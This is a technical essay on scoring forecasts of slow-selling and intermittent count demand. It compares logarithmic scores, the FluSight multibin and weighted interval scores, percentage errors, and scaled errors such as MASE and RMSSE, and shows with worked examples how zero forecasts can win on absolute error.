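Kernel density estimation, a common way to smooth continuous data, places a small bell curve on each simulated value and adds up the curves. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, suggest it for large sets of simulated weather forecasts. Bosse and colleagues think it may be unsuitable for whole numbers, and their package doesn't calculate the logarithmic score for count forecasts given as simulated samples. The curves also give a density instead of a probability, which causes a separate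 problem.

### Densities and probabilities

It is a mistake to compare a negative log-likelihood computed from a probability with one computed from a density. A Poisson forecast assigns a probability to each count, whereas a normal forecast assigns probability to ranges of numbers, and its value at any single number is a density, meaning probability per unit of demand. The inlabru tutorial defines the logarithmic score for both, and each version works when all the forecasts are of the same kind. The mistake is easy to make when a table lists a normal benchmark beside a Poisson one, as Chapados's tables do.

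Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1. The highest density of a normal distribution is 0.399 divided by its standard deviation, so it exceeds 1 when the standard deviation is below about 0.4. The NLL is then negative for outcomes near the mean, which is better than the score of 0 for a forecast that assigns probability 1 to the correct count.

Two forecasters predict an item's demand, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.05. One reports this distribution, and the other reports a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

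| Forecast | No sale (nats) | One unit (nats) | Expected score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.20 |
| Normal, scored by density | −0.55 | 8.45 | −0.08 |
| Normal, scored by probability | 0.02 | 3.81 | 0.23 |

The normal forecast, when scored by its density, scores better on average than the true distribution. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this because the two forecasts are effectively scored by different rules.

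The last row shows the repair. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a count y of at least 1 is the area under the curve from y − ½ to y + ½:

P(y) = Φ((y + ½ − μ)/σ) − Φ((y − ½ − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which gives the probability of a value up to its argument. Zero receives the whole area below ½, including the part below zero:

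P(0) = Φ((½ − μ)/σ)

These probabilities add up to 1, and the Poisson forecast wins again, by 0.20 to 0.23.

Converting a normal forecast into probabilities for counts requires a choice about the area below −½. An analyst can add it to the probability of zero, or discard it and scale up the rest. For a normal forecast with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1, adding it gives zero a probability of 0.58, while discarding it gives 0.47. Adding it makes sense if negative demand just means that nobody bought anything. Because the choice changes the forecast, the forecaster should make it before the test.

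Densities, unlike probabilities, also depend on the unit of measurement. Recording sales in single units instead of boxes of twelve divides every density by 12 and raises the NLL by ln 12, about 2.5 nats, although the forecast hasn't changed.

For large counts, the difference between a density and a probability hardly matters. Held and Meyer compared one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland, some from negative binomial models and some from models of the logarithm of the count. Typical errors were in the thousands of cases, so a density was almost the same as the probability of an interval one case wide. The scores of 7.71 for the two negative binomial models and 7.73 for one of the logarithmic models are therefore comparable. Converting densities to probabilities also does little to change the penalty for outcomes far in the tails. In the month with 24 units, it lowers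 the penalty of the normal forecast only from 265 to 257 nats.

### Near misses and the influenza contests

If a forecaster puts most of the probability on 9 units and 10 units sell, the negative log-likelihood gives no credit for the probability on 9. Replacing the logarithm with another function of the probability on 10 wouldn't help, because only the logarithm gives a proper score. An earlier proof of this covered only differentiable functions, but McCutcheon (2019) shows in *In favor of logarithmic scoring* that it also holds for functions that aren't differentiable. A score that gives credit for near misses must therefore also use the probabilities of other counts, and how to do so was disputed in the CDC's influenza contests.

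Teams in these contests, known as FluSight, predicted the percentage of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness and the timing and height of the season's peak. They gave a probability to each week or each 0.1-percentage-point bin, so the scoring works as it does for counts. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, an early version of the rules, added the probabilities of the correct bin and its two neighbours before taking the logarithm. If a team gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to weeks 44, 45 and 46 and the season began in week 45, its penalty was −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Later contests still included one neighbour on each side for timing, but included five for the percentages.

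The statistician Johannes Bracher objected to this "multibin" score in a letter to *PNAS* and showed in a longer paper, *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), that it isn't proper. Adding up the probabilities of neighbouring bins is equivalent, apart from a constant, to blurring the forecast, so that each bin has the average probability of the bins around it, and then applying the ordinary logarithmic score. Since the ordinary score is proper, a team does best when the blurred forecast matches its beliefs, which means submitting a forecast narrower than those beliefs.

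In Bracher's simplest example, a team thinks the peak is equally likely in weeks 3, 4 and 5. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.27, while claiming to be certain of week 4 has a penalty of 0. In another example, the team thinks week 4 is the most likely, but the forecast with the lowest expected penalty gives weeks 3 and 5 a probability of one half each and week 4 a probability of zero.

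For slow-selling products, a wrong forecast could then score better than the correct one. Suppose demand is Poisson with mean 0.3, and the score counts one neighbour on each side of the observed value and caps the penalty at 10. Nothing sells in 74% of periods, yet a forecast that exactly one unit will sell in every period has an expected penalty of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the true distribution.

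Bracher also reworked real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season. Narrowing them in this way improved the average score on all seven targets without adding any information about influenza. For the percentage one week ahead, the penalty fell from 0.30 to 0.19. The altered forecasts had spikes with gaps between them, so they would be of little use to a health official. Bracher doubted that any team had done this on purpose but thought it could happen by accident, since teams routinely tune their models to the score used to evaluate them. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes the system of at least one team that avoided the problem. That team used the ordinary logarithmic score for most of its own evaluation, partly because it is proper.

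Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had used the score in a study of several FluSight seasons, had already acknowledged that it was improper. They argued that it measured "accuracy of practical significance". For example, a health department planning for a peak in week 5 loses little if the peak comes in week 6. Their reply to Bracher's letter discussed how useful different scores are in public health.

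From the 2019/20 season, the CDC counted only the probability of the correct bin. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes this change to Bracher's letter and the reply. The cap of 10 stayed, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. Bracher had the better argument, because a score that rewards teams for hiding their uncertainty defeats the purpose of asking for probabilities. But the change also removed all credit for near misses, which the organisers still had reason to give.

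One compromise is to use wide bins that don't overlap. The West Nile contest scored ranges of case counts this way, and without the cap such a score is proper for the ranges. But if one range ends at 9 and the next begins at 10, a forecast of 9 again gets no credit when 10 occurs. Scores also depend on the bin width. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) notes that some influenza studies used bins of 0.5 instead of 0.1 and that the effect of this choice is unclear. Part of the effect can be calculated. When a forecast spreads probability evenly over five narrow bins, merging them lowers the penalty by ln 5, or 1.6 nats.

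The next change came with COVID-19, mostly for practical reasons. Case numbers varied so much between places and weeks that no single set of bins would work. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many US teams, therefore asked for the median and 11 prediction intervals instead of a full distribution. The logarithmic score can't be calculated from these. In a 2021 paper, Bracher, Reich and two co-authors described its replacement, the weighted interval score.

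The penalty for a single interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α is its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An 80% interval from 20 to 60 cases scores 40 if 50 cases occur, and 40 + 10 · 5 = 90 if 65 occur. The weighted interval score is a weighted average of these penalties and the absolute error of the median. With many evenly spaced intervals, it approaches the ranked probability score, another proper score that takes distance into account.

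The NLL and the weighted interval score can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts, one with mean 60 and size 4 and the other with mean 80 and size 10, when the count turns out to be 190. The first has the better NLL, 9.37 against 9.69, because its tail is heavier. The second has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 in the figures that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) published in a *Correction*. If the count were patients needing hospital beds and a planner prepared for the 95% quantile, the first forecast would lead to 118 beds and the second to 128, leaving 72 and 62 patients without a bed.

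FluSight later adopted the weighted interval score too. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports on 26 teams whose predictions of weekly hospital admissions were scored with it.

For intermittent series, the interval format can hide differences between forecasts. The hub's quantiles include the 75% and 80% levels but none between. Suppose one forecaster gives zero sales a probability of 0.76 and another gives 0.79, and both put the rest on one unit. All their reported quantiles match, so they get the same weighted interval score whatever the outcome, but their NLLs still differ.

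## How does dividing by in-sample variation remove scale dependence?

Unlike the negative log-likelihood, the two scaled errors start from the distance between the forecast and the actual count, measured in units of the product. This distance is usually larger for products that sell more.

For example, a shop tests two forecasters on two items with Poisson demand, one averaging 100 units a month and the other 0.3. Forecaster A predicts 100 for the fast item and 1.3 for the slow one, more than four times its true mean. Forecaster B predicts 102 for the fast item, 2% too high, and 0.3 for the slow one. The expected squared error is the variance of demand plus the square of the mistake in the mean, so A's expected squared errors are 100 and 1.3, and B's are 104 and 0.3. A has the lower average, 50.7 against 52.2, although its mistake is much larger relative to the item's mean.

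*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of error measures, notes that a business may want this, because its fast sellers may be the products it cares about most. But the units are often arbitrary. If the slow item is a box of 100 screws and the shop starts counting screws, the squared errors on that item become 10,000 times as large, and B scores far better.

### Percentage errors and zero sales

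An obvious remedy is to divide each error by the actual count. With y for the count and f for the point forecast, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is

MAPE = 100 · average of |y − f| / y

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, call this the most popular measure in practice. However, it requires division by zero when nothing sells. This problem affected 271 of 6,882 monthly forecasts (4%) in their data from a European maker of household products, and it would affect 90% for the Royal Air Force parts.

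*Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) reports that many commercial packages leave out periods with no demand when they calculate MAPE. This can reward forecasts that are far too high. If demand is Poisson with mean 0.3, demand is one unit in most of the remaining periods. A forecast of one unit in every period then has a MAPE of about 7%, compared with 72% for a forecast of 0.3 and 100% for a forecast of zero.

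The "symmetric" MAPE instead divides by the average of the count and the forecast. It is no better here, because every positive forecast has an error of 200% when nothing sells, whether the forecast was 0.01 or 100.

On series without zeros, the ordinary MAPE favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) stated the reverse, which Hyndman later corrected in *Errors on percentage errors* on R-bloggers.

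### The scaled MSE and scaled MAE

The scaled errors divide by a single number for the whole series, calculated from the fitting data. If the fitting counts are y₁ to y_T and their mean is ȳ, their variance and mean absolute deviation are

s² = (1/T) · Σ (y_t − ȳ)²

d = (1/T) · Σ |y_t − ȳ|

For the h test periods after T, with point forecasts f_t,

scaled MSE = [(1/h) · Σ (y_t − f_t)²] / s²

scaled MAE = [(1/h) · Σ |y_t − f_t|] / d

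Chapados uses these scaling factors and calls the results relative MSE and relative MAE. Some software divides by T − 1 instead of T when it calculates the variance, which makes little difference unless the history is short.

Multiplying the whole series by a constant c, as when counting screws instead of boxes, leaves both measures unchanged. The forecasts and errors are also multiplied by c, so the squared errors and s² are both multiplied by c², the absolute errors and d are both multiplied by c, and the factor cancels in each measure. Adding a constant to every count, such as a standing order for 50 units a month, changes neither measure because it shifts the counts, forecasts and mean equally.

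The variance s² is the mean squared error of forecasting ȳ in every fitting period, so a scaled MSE of 1 means that the mean squared error in the test equalled the variance of the past data around their mean. A scaled MAE of 1 has the same interpretation for absolute errors.

The past mean, ȳ, usually scores slightly above 1 on new data because it is the constant that fits the old data best. With 24 independent periods of history and a true variance of σ², the expected squared error of ȳ in the next period is σ² · (1 + 1/24), while the expected value of s² is σ² · (1 − 1/24). The ratio is 25/23, or about 1.09. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) gives the same explanation for why a related score is usually above 1.

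Scaling divides every forecaster's error on a series by the same number, so it changes how much that series counts in an average over many series, but not which forecaster wins on it. With long histories, the shop's two items have variances of 100 and 0.3. Forecaster A then has scaled MSEs of 1 and 4.33, and B has 1.04 and 1. B now wins clearly, with an average of 1.02 against A's 2.67.

### Other scaling factors

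Hyndman and Koehler proposed a different scaling factor, the in-sample error of the naive forecast, which predicts that each count will equal the one before it. Their measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), and its counterpart for squared errors is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE):

MASE = MAE / [(1/(T − 1)) · Σ |y_t − y_{t−1}|]

RMSSE = √( MSE / [(1/(T − 1)) · Σ (y_t − y_{t−1})²] )

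Here MAE and MSE are the errors on the test data, and the sums run from the second fitting period to the last. The RMSSE was the official accuracy measure of the M5 competition for retail sales forecasts. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) gives a seasonal version, in which the naive forecast repeats the count from one season earlier, such as the same day last week.

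A MASE of 2 means the test errors were on average about twice as large as the in-sample errors of the naive forecast. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) questions whether practitioners can do much with such a number. The comparison is also uneven for forecasts several periods ahead, because the naive errors in the denominator are for one period. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step, even the best forecast 12 periods ahead has an expected squared error 12 times that of a single step, so its RMSSE is about 3.5.

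Another common choice is the in-sample mean, which gives MAE/ȳ and MSE/ȳ². Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, use a variant for daily pasta sales at a US supermarket. They divide each squared error by the squared running mean (the average of all sales up to the day of the forecast). They also call the result "scaled mean squared error", so readers need to check which definition a paper uses.

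The two versions can differ greatly. The table compares them for four of Berry and West's pasta items, assuming a forecast whose mean squared error equals the variance of sales. The last row is approximate because the published mean and variance are rounded.

| Item | Mean daily sales | Variance | MSE / variance | MSE / squared mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9.6 | 30.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1 | 0.94 |
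| A | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.2 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |

Dividing by the mean makes slow items look hard to forecast even when the forecasts are equally good. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* by constructing artificial forecasts of the same quality for every department in the M5 data. The mean absolute error was 0.24 in a hobby department that sold 0.32 units per item and day, and 0.90 in a food department that sold 2.45. Dividing by mean sales reversed the order, giving 0.77 for hobbies and 0.37 for food. From either pair of numbers, a manager could have wrongly concluded that one department needed better forecasts.

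The scaled MSE avoids this problem when demand is Poisson with a constant mean. A perfect forecast then has a scaled MSE of about 1 on a long series, whether the mean is 0.3 or 100. But when part of the variation is predictable, the problem returns. Scaling still removes the units, but slow items remain less predictable than fast ones. Suppose demand is 50% above average in one week and 50% below in the next, and the forecaster knows this. With an average demand of m, the variance of the series is m + 0.25m², and the squared error of a perfect forecast averages m. The scaled MSE is then 0.93 for an item averaging 0.3 units a week and 0.04 for one averaging 100.

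### Converting between the scaled MSE and the RMSSE

In a long stationary series, one whose mean, variance and correlations don't change over time, the two squared measures have an exact relationship. It depends on the lag-one autocorrelation r, the correlation between each count and the next. If the mean is μ and the variance is σ², the average squared error of the naive forecast is

E(y_t − y_{t−1})² = E[(y_t − μ) − (y_{t−1} − μ)]² = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2(1 − r) · σ²

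The squared RMSSE is the test MSE divided by this quantity, and the scaled MSE is the test MSE divided by σ². Therefore

scaled MSE = 2(1 − r) · RMSSE²

| Autocorrelation r | Naive squared error / variance | RMSSE when scaled MSE is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.24 |

If successive counts are uncorrelated, forecasting the mean already gives an RMSSE of 0.71, so a score below 1 shows little skill. Damato and colleagues used RMSSE as their scaled squared error, and the best method in their experiment scored 0.702 on the Royal Air Force parts. That is close to what a constant mean would score on uncorrelated demand, although 0.702 is an average over 5,000 series, and scores on individual series may differ greatly.

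The absolute versions have no such general formula, because the average gap between neighbouring counts also depends on the shape of their distribution. When periods are independent, the average gap equals the mean absolute deviation if every count is 0 or 1, and is 1.41 times that deviation if demand is normally distributed.

Since the naive error depends on the order of the counts, two histories with the same counts can have very different scaling factors. For example, two parts might each sell one unit in 12 of 24 months and nothing in the other 12. The first part alternates between months with and without a sale, while the second sells nothing for a year and then one unit every month. Both have a variance of 0.25 and a mean absolute deviation of 0.5, so a test error of one unit has a scaled MSE of 4 and a scaled MAE of 2 for either part. But the same error has a MASE of 1 for the first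 part and 23 for the second. Prestwich and colleagues note that industrial series often have streaks or frequent alternation, so real demand can resemble either part.

They also repeat a more general complaint about the MASE, that two series with identical forecasts and test demand can receive different scores because their histories differ. This is true of every in-sample scaling factor, including the variance.

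### Trends and other changes

A variance measures spread around a fixed mean. If the level of sales moves, the variance includes that movement, so dividing by it makes the same forecast error look smaller as the history gets longer.

If a product's sales rise by one unit a month, the trend alone adds (T² − 1)/12 to the variance of sales over T months. The table assumes expected sales of 51 units in the first month and random variation around the trend with a variance of 25. A perfect forecast therefore has an expected squared error of 25 in every case, and the table divides this by the expected value of each scaling factor.

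| Months of history | In-sample variance | Scaled MSE | MSE / squared mean | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 72 | 0.35 | 0.0064 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 325 | 0.077 | 0.0039 | 0.70 |
| 120 | 1,225 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.70 |

The forecast is equally good in all three rows, but its scaled MSE is 17 times lower with ten years of history than with two. A forecast that is 10 units too high every month has an expected squared error of 125 and still scores 0.10 with ten years of history. A value of 1 also loses its usual meaning, because forecasting next month's sales with the past mean would score about 3 now that sales are far from that mean.

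A random walk has the same effect, even without a steady trend. If each step has variance σ², the expected in-sample variance is σ² · (T² − 1)/(6T), or roughly σ² · T/6. That is about 4σ² after 24 periods, 10σ² after 60 and 20σ² after 120. The best possible one-step forecast has an expected squared error of σ², so dividing by these variances gives scaled errors of about 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, while its RMSSE stays near 1.

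Differences between neighbouring periods are usually steadier than the level of the series, and *Modern Forecasting* gives this as the statistical reason for using the MASE. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* accepts the MASE and RMSSE for series with trends or random-walk behaviour, and advises against dividing by the in-sample mean. The same advice should apply to dividing by the in-sample variance.

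No scaling factor computed in-sample removes scale dependence if demand changes abruptly at the start of the test period. For example, a product might have Poisson demand that averages 100 units a week until a competitor arrives and 1 unit a week afterwards. A forecast of 6 is then six times too high and has an expected squared error of 26. Its scaled MSE is only 0.26 and its RMSSE is 0.36, because both scale the error by the variation in demand when sales were high.

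### Small denominators

Slow products have the opposite problem, since a short history may contain almost no variation. If a part sold one unit in 24 months, its mean monthly sales are 1/24, or 0.042, and the variance is 1/24 − (1/24)² = 0.040. The 23 months without a sale each deviate from the mean by 1/24 and the month with the sale deviates by 23/24, so the mean absolute deviation is (23 × 1/24 + 23/24)/24 = 0.080.

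If 24 units then sell in the first test month and the forecast was the past mean, the score for that month depends heavily on the scaling factor. For the two naive factors, the table assumes that the single earlier sale was not in the first or last month of the history.

| Measure | Scaling factor | Score for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled MSE | 0.040 | 14,400 |
| Scaled MAE | 0.080 | 300 |
| RMSSE | 0.087 (before the root) | 81 |
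| MASE | 0.087 | 276 |
| MAE / mean | 0.042 | 575 |
| MSE / squared mean | 0.0017 | 330,600 |

If 999 other parts each score 1 that month, this part raises the average scaled MSE to 15.4 and the average scaled MAE to 1.3. The forecast missed a large order, but the penalty is this large mostly because of the part's history. If the earlier sale had been for 24 units instead of one, the variance would have been 23, and the same test month would have scored 23 on the scaled MSE and 12 on the scaled MAE.

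Chapados's results for 3,055 series of spare-part demand probably include cases like this. The first fits used only 24 months of data, and two-thirds of the series had rare and highly variable demand. One month ahead, all six methods had a scaled MSE between 132.39 and 132.51, while their scaled MAEs were between 1.83 and 1.98. A few series could produce such a high average MSE. If a part with one sale in 24 months then had an order for 240 units, the scaled squared error for that month would be about 1.4 million. Averaged over 24 test months and 3,055 series, that error would add nearly 20 to the scaled MSE, so seven such parts could account for the reported scores. Every method would miss such an order by almost the same amount, which would also explain why the six scores are so close.

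Both scaled errors are undefined when the history is all zeros, because s² and d are then zero. They are also undefined for any other constant history, such as exactly one sale every month, although dividing by the mean still works in that case. All-zero histories are common among slow-selling parts. If demand is Poisson and averages one unit every 20 months, about 30% of parts will have no sales in 24 months.

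### Exclusion, floors and pooling

The simplest fix is to exclude series whose scaling factor is zero or very small. This removes the slowest-selling parts from the test, including all those that have not sold yet. It also biases the remaining sample. In the example with one sale every 20 months, the parts that sold at least once averaged 0.072 units a month in the past, although their true mean is 0.05. A method that forecasts the past mean will therefore seem to forecast 43% too much. The method's forecasts for the excluded parts are zero, which is too low, but the test doesn't count them.

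A floor keeps these series by replacing any scaling factor below a chosen minimum with that minimum. With a floor of 0.25 on the variance, the month with 24 units scores about 2,300 instead of 14,400. But the floor has units, so the measure is no longer independent of scale. If the 24 units are boxes of twelve and the analyst counts single pieces, the variance is 5.75, the floor doesn't apply, and the score is 14,400 again. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* objects similarly to percentage errors with a floor, since no single threshold suits both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. Errors also count as raw errors in series whose scaling factors are below the floor, so the slowest parts have less influence than the others.

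Pooling calculates one scaling factor from many series, for example by dividing the total absolute error by total demand. The denominator is then almost never zero. However, dividing every error by the same number ranks methods as the raw errors do, so fast sellers dominate again. A compromise is to pool only items that sell at similar rates. Suppose 99 parts each sold one unit in 24 months and one part sold 24 units in a single month. Their average variance is 0.27, and a later order for 24 units scores about 2,100. That is still high, but parts with no sales can now be scored with the group's factor. The analyst has to choose the groups, preferably before seeing the results.

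Analysts can also pool errors over time. An analyst who moves the start date and recalculates the variance at every step changes the weight of later errors. Once the month with 24 units is added to the history, the variance rises from 0.040 to 22. If another 24 units sell the next month, the scaled MSE for that month is 24 instead of 14,400. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) uses one constant factor from the entire training series, partly so that stretches near zero don't dominate the result. A constant factor treats all test periods alike, but it may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

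Modern Forecasting prefers dividing by a benchmark method's error on the same test periods to using in-sample factors. Trends and sudden changes then affect both the numerator and the denominator. Hyndman and Koehler object that this requires several forecasts for each series and that the denominator can again be tiny when demand is intermittent. Modern Forecasting recommends the simple mean as the benchmark for such series. If a part sold one unit in 24 months and sells nothing in the test periods, that benchmark's squared error is 0.0017. Another method that forecasts 0.3 units a month then has a relative squared error of 52.

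## What do the two scaled errors reward, and what do they hide?

Scaling doesn't change which forecast does best on a given series, so predicting the mean still gives the lowest expected squared error, and predicting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. If an item sells in fewer than half of all periods, its median is zero, so a forecaster can get a good scaled MAE by predicting that it will never sell.

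### Why one measure favours the mean and the other the median

Suppose a count Y has mean μ and variance σ², and the point forecast is f. Then

E(Y − f)² = E[(Y − μ) + (μ − f)]² = σ² + (μ − f)²

The cross term disappears because Y − μ averages to zero. The forecaster can't change σ², and the other term is zero only when f equals μ.

For the absolute error, consider raising the forecast from f by a small step δ that doesn't pass any possible count. The error grows by δ if the count is at or below f and shrinks by δ if it is above, so the expected error changes by

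δ · [P(Y ≤ f) − P(Y > f)]

This is negative as long as P(Y ≤ f) is below 0.5. Raising the forecast therefore helps until it reaches the median, the first value at which P(Y ≤ f) is at least 0.5.

Dividing by a fixed scaling factor doesn't change which forecast minimises the expected error, so the MASE still favours the median and the RMSSE still favours the mean. Percentage errors divide by the count being forecast, which can change the best forecast. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with a skewed continuous distribution whose mean is 2 and median is 1.68. The forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is only 0.69.

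This matters when choosing a forecasting method as well as when fitting a model. According to Modern Forecasting, anyone who picks the method with the lowest absolute error is also picking the one whose forecasts are closest to the median.

Mean absolute error can rank an ignorant forecaster above a well-informed one who reports the mean. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. The informed forecaster knew the process and reported the true mean for each day, while the ignorant one reported 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher mean absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. When the informed forecaster instead reported the median, which was 0.455 times the mean, the mean absolute error fell to 0.86.

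### Scoring the slow item

Demand for the slow item is Poisson with mean 0.3. With a long history, the in-sample variance is 0.3 and the mean absolute deviation is 0.444. Empty periods contribute 0.741 × 0.3 = 0.222 to that deviation, and periods with demand contribute the same amount because deviations above and below the mean balance. The zero forecast has an expected squared error of 0.3 + 0.3² = 0.39 and an expected absolute error of 0.3, the average demand.

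| Point forecast | Scaled MSE | Scaled MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the true mean) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 (the true median) | 1.30 | 0.67 |

A forecaster who knows this item's true distribution and reports its mean, 0.3, does best on scaled mean squared error, but on scaled mean absolute error a forecast of zero has an expected error a third lower. The zero forecast's absolute error is 0.3 smaller in every empty period and 0.3 larger in every period with a sale. It therefore has the lower total whenever more than half of the test periods are empty, whether the other periods each had one sale or 24. In a six-month test of this item, the zero forecast beats the true mean on absolute error 82% of the time, ties 14% and loses 4%.

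The same calculation works for any item with mean demand m below 1. Only a count of zero lies below the mean, so the mean absolute deviation is 2m · P(0), and the zero forecast has a scaled MAE of 1/(2 · P(0)). For Poisson demand, P(0) is e^(−m), which gives

scaled MAE of the zero forecast = e^m / 2

scaled MSE of the zero forecast = (m + m²) / m = 1 + m

| Mean demand | Probability of no sale | Scaled MSE of forecasting 0 | Scaled MAE of forecasting 0 | Scaled MAE of forecasting 1 |
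|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.693 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.90 | 1.23 | 0.97 |

The crossover comes at m = ln 2, or about 0.693, where the probability of no sale is one half and every forecast from 0 to 1 has the same expected absolute error. Above it, the median is 1 and the zero forecast scores worse on both measures.

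When counts are overdispersed, forecasting zero can minimize scaled MAE even at much higher means. An item whose monthly sales follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 2 and size 0.2 sells nothing in 62% of months. Forecasting zero for that item gives a scaled MAE of 0.74, the lowest possible.

The table also shows that the best achievable scaled MAE varies between items. The best score to expect is 0.67 at a mean of 0.3 and 0.53 at a mean of 0.05. Tichy and colleagues similarly complain that the unscaled error doesn't show whether a value reflects unavoidable Poisson noise or a poor forecast.

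### The car-parts experiment

Snyder and colleagues encountered the zero-forecast problem in real data. They kept the 1,046 car parts that had complete records, demand in at least ten months, and some demand in both the first 15 and the last 15 months. These parts had demand about once every 2.5 months, and the variance of that demand was on average 1.9 times its mean. The last 6 of the 51 months were again the test data.

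The study used the MASE, which has the same numerator as the scaled MAE. It reports the MASE, like the likelihood, as 100 times a log ratio against the static Poisson, signed so that higher is better. A MASE gain of 10 means the average error is e^(−0.1), or 0.90, times that of the static Poisson. The table gives some of the results. In the dynamic models the mean follows recent demand, and in the damped version it also drifts back to a long-run level. The unrestricted models have a separate parameter for the spread of demand, while the restricted ones tie the spread to how fast the mean adapts. The Harvey-Fernandes method is similar to the restricted undamped model. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities with the observed count.

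| Method | MASE, one month ahead | Likelihood, one month ahead | Ranked probability score, one month ahead | MASE, six-month total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero forecast | 68.4 | −∞ | 10.0 | 26.8 |
| Harvey-Fernandes | 25.7 | 16.0 | 24.9 | 35.7 |
| Undamped negative binomial, restricted | 23.3 | 15.1 | 23.2 | 34.5 |
| Undamped negative binomial, unrestricted | 18.9 | 20.1 | 26.9 | 31.7 |
| Damped negative binomial, unrestricted | 15.9 | 20.5 | 25.7 | 25.3 |
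| Static negative binomial | 0.0 | 14.5 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| Static Poisson | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

One month ahead, the zero forecast had by far the best MASE. Its gain of 68.4 means that its error was about half the static Poisson's, while the runner-up, Harvey-Fernandes, had 77% of the static Poisson's error. But the zero forecast scored minus infinity on likelihood. The two unrestricted negative binomial models led on that measure with gains of about 20, giving the six test months about 1.22 times the likelihood that the static Poisson did. Snyder and colleagues remark that following the MASE would mean holding no safety stock of any part.

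The static negative binomial shows a different weakness of the MASE. It improved the likelihood by 14.5 but left the MASE unchanged, because both static models forecast the past mean and so made identical errors.

That detail also helps explain why the zero forecast won so easily. The experiment scored means with a measure that favours medians. A part with demand in 40% of months has a median demand of zero. If the models had reported their medians, they would also have forecast zero for many parts, and the zero forecast would probably have lost most of its lead.

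Even so, a gain of 68.4 is more than steady demand would produce. If 60% of months have no demand and the mean is below 1, the error of the zero forecast should be about 1/(2 × 0.6) = 0.83 times that of the mean, a gain of only 18. Demand for many parts probably fell in the test months, which left the static mean too high and made any low forecast look better by comparison. The gains of the dynamic models, which can lower their forecasts as demand falls, fit this explanation.

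The zero forecast lost its lead when the task was to predict total demand over six months, since few six-month totals are zero. Similarly, its scaled MAE for the slow item rises from 0.67 to 1.68 when the target is six-month demand, which averages 1.8 units with a median of 2. Snyder and colleagues expected that the zero forecast would have done even better on the MASE if they had included the slower parts, though firms often supply such parts by special order.

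### What the scaled MSE hides

With steady demand and a long history, the scaled MSE has an expected value of 1 + (μ − f)²/σ², so it penalises a forecast only for having the wrong mean. Kolassa's Poisson and negative binomial forecasts have the same mean, so they get the same scaled MSE however many units sell. In Gneiting's terms, the squared error of the predictive mean is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because every distribution with the right mean gets the lowest expected score.

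The penalty for a wrong mean can also be small. For Poisson demand averaging 0.05 units per period, forecasting zero raises the expected squared error by only 5% compared with forecasting the true mean. A sensible method can easily lose more than that because its forecasts are noisy. When counts are independent with variance σ², exponential smoothing that gives the latest count a weight of α has an expected squared error of σ² · (1 + α/(2 − α)). With a weight of 0.2, the noise adds 11%, so forecasting zero beats this method on squared error whenever a Poisson item averages less than 0.11 units per period.

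Something like this may have happened with the Royal Air Force parts. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, concluded from these data that errors measured period by period are unsuitable for intermittent demand. Prestwich and colleagues report that in the later journal version, the zero forecast beat exponential smoothing on both root mean squared error and absolute error. The true mean has a lower expected squared error than zero, but an estimate of the mean may not. A long average is safer than a quick-reacting one, since the mean of 60 independent months adds only 1/60 to the expected error.

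In a short test, the worse forecast can score better by luck. Of two constant forecasts, the one closer to the average test count always has the lower squared error. In a six-month test of the slow item, the zero forecast beats the true mean if nothing sells, which happens 17% of the time.

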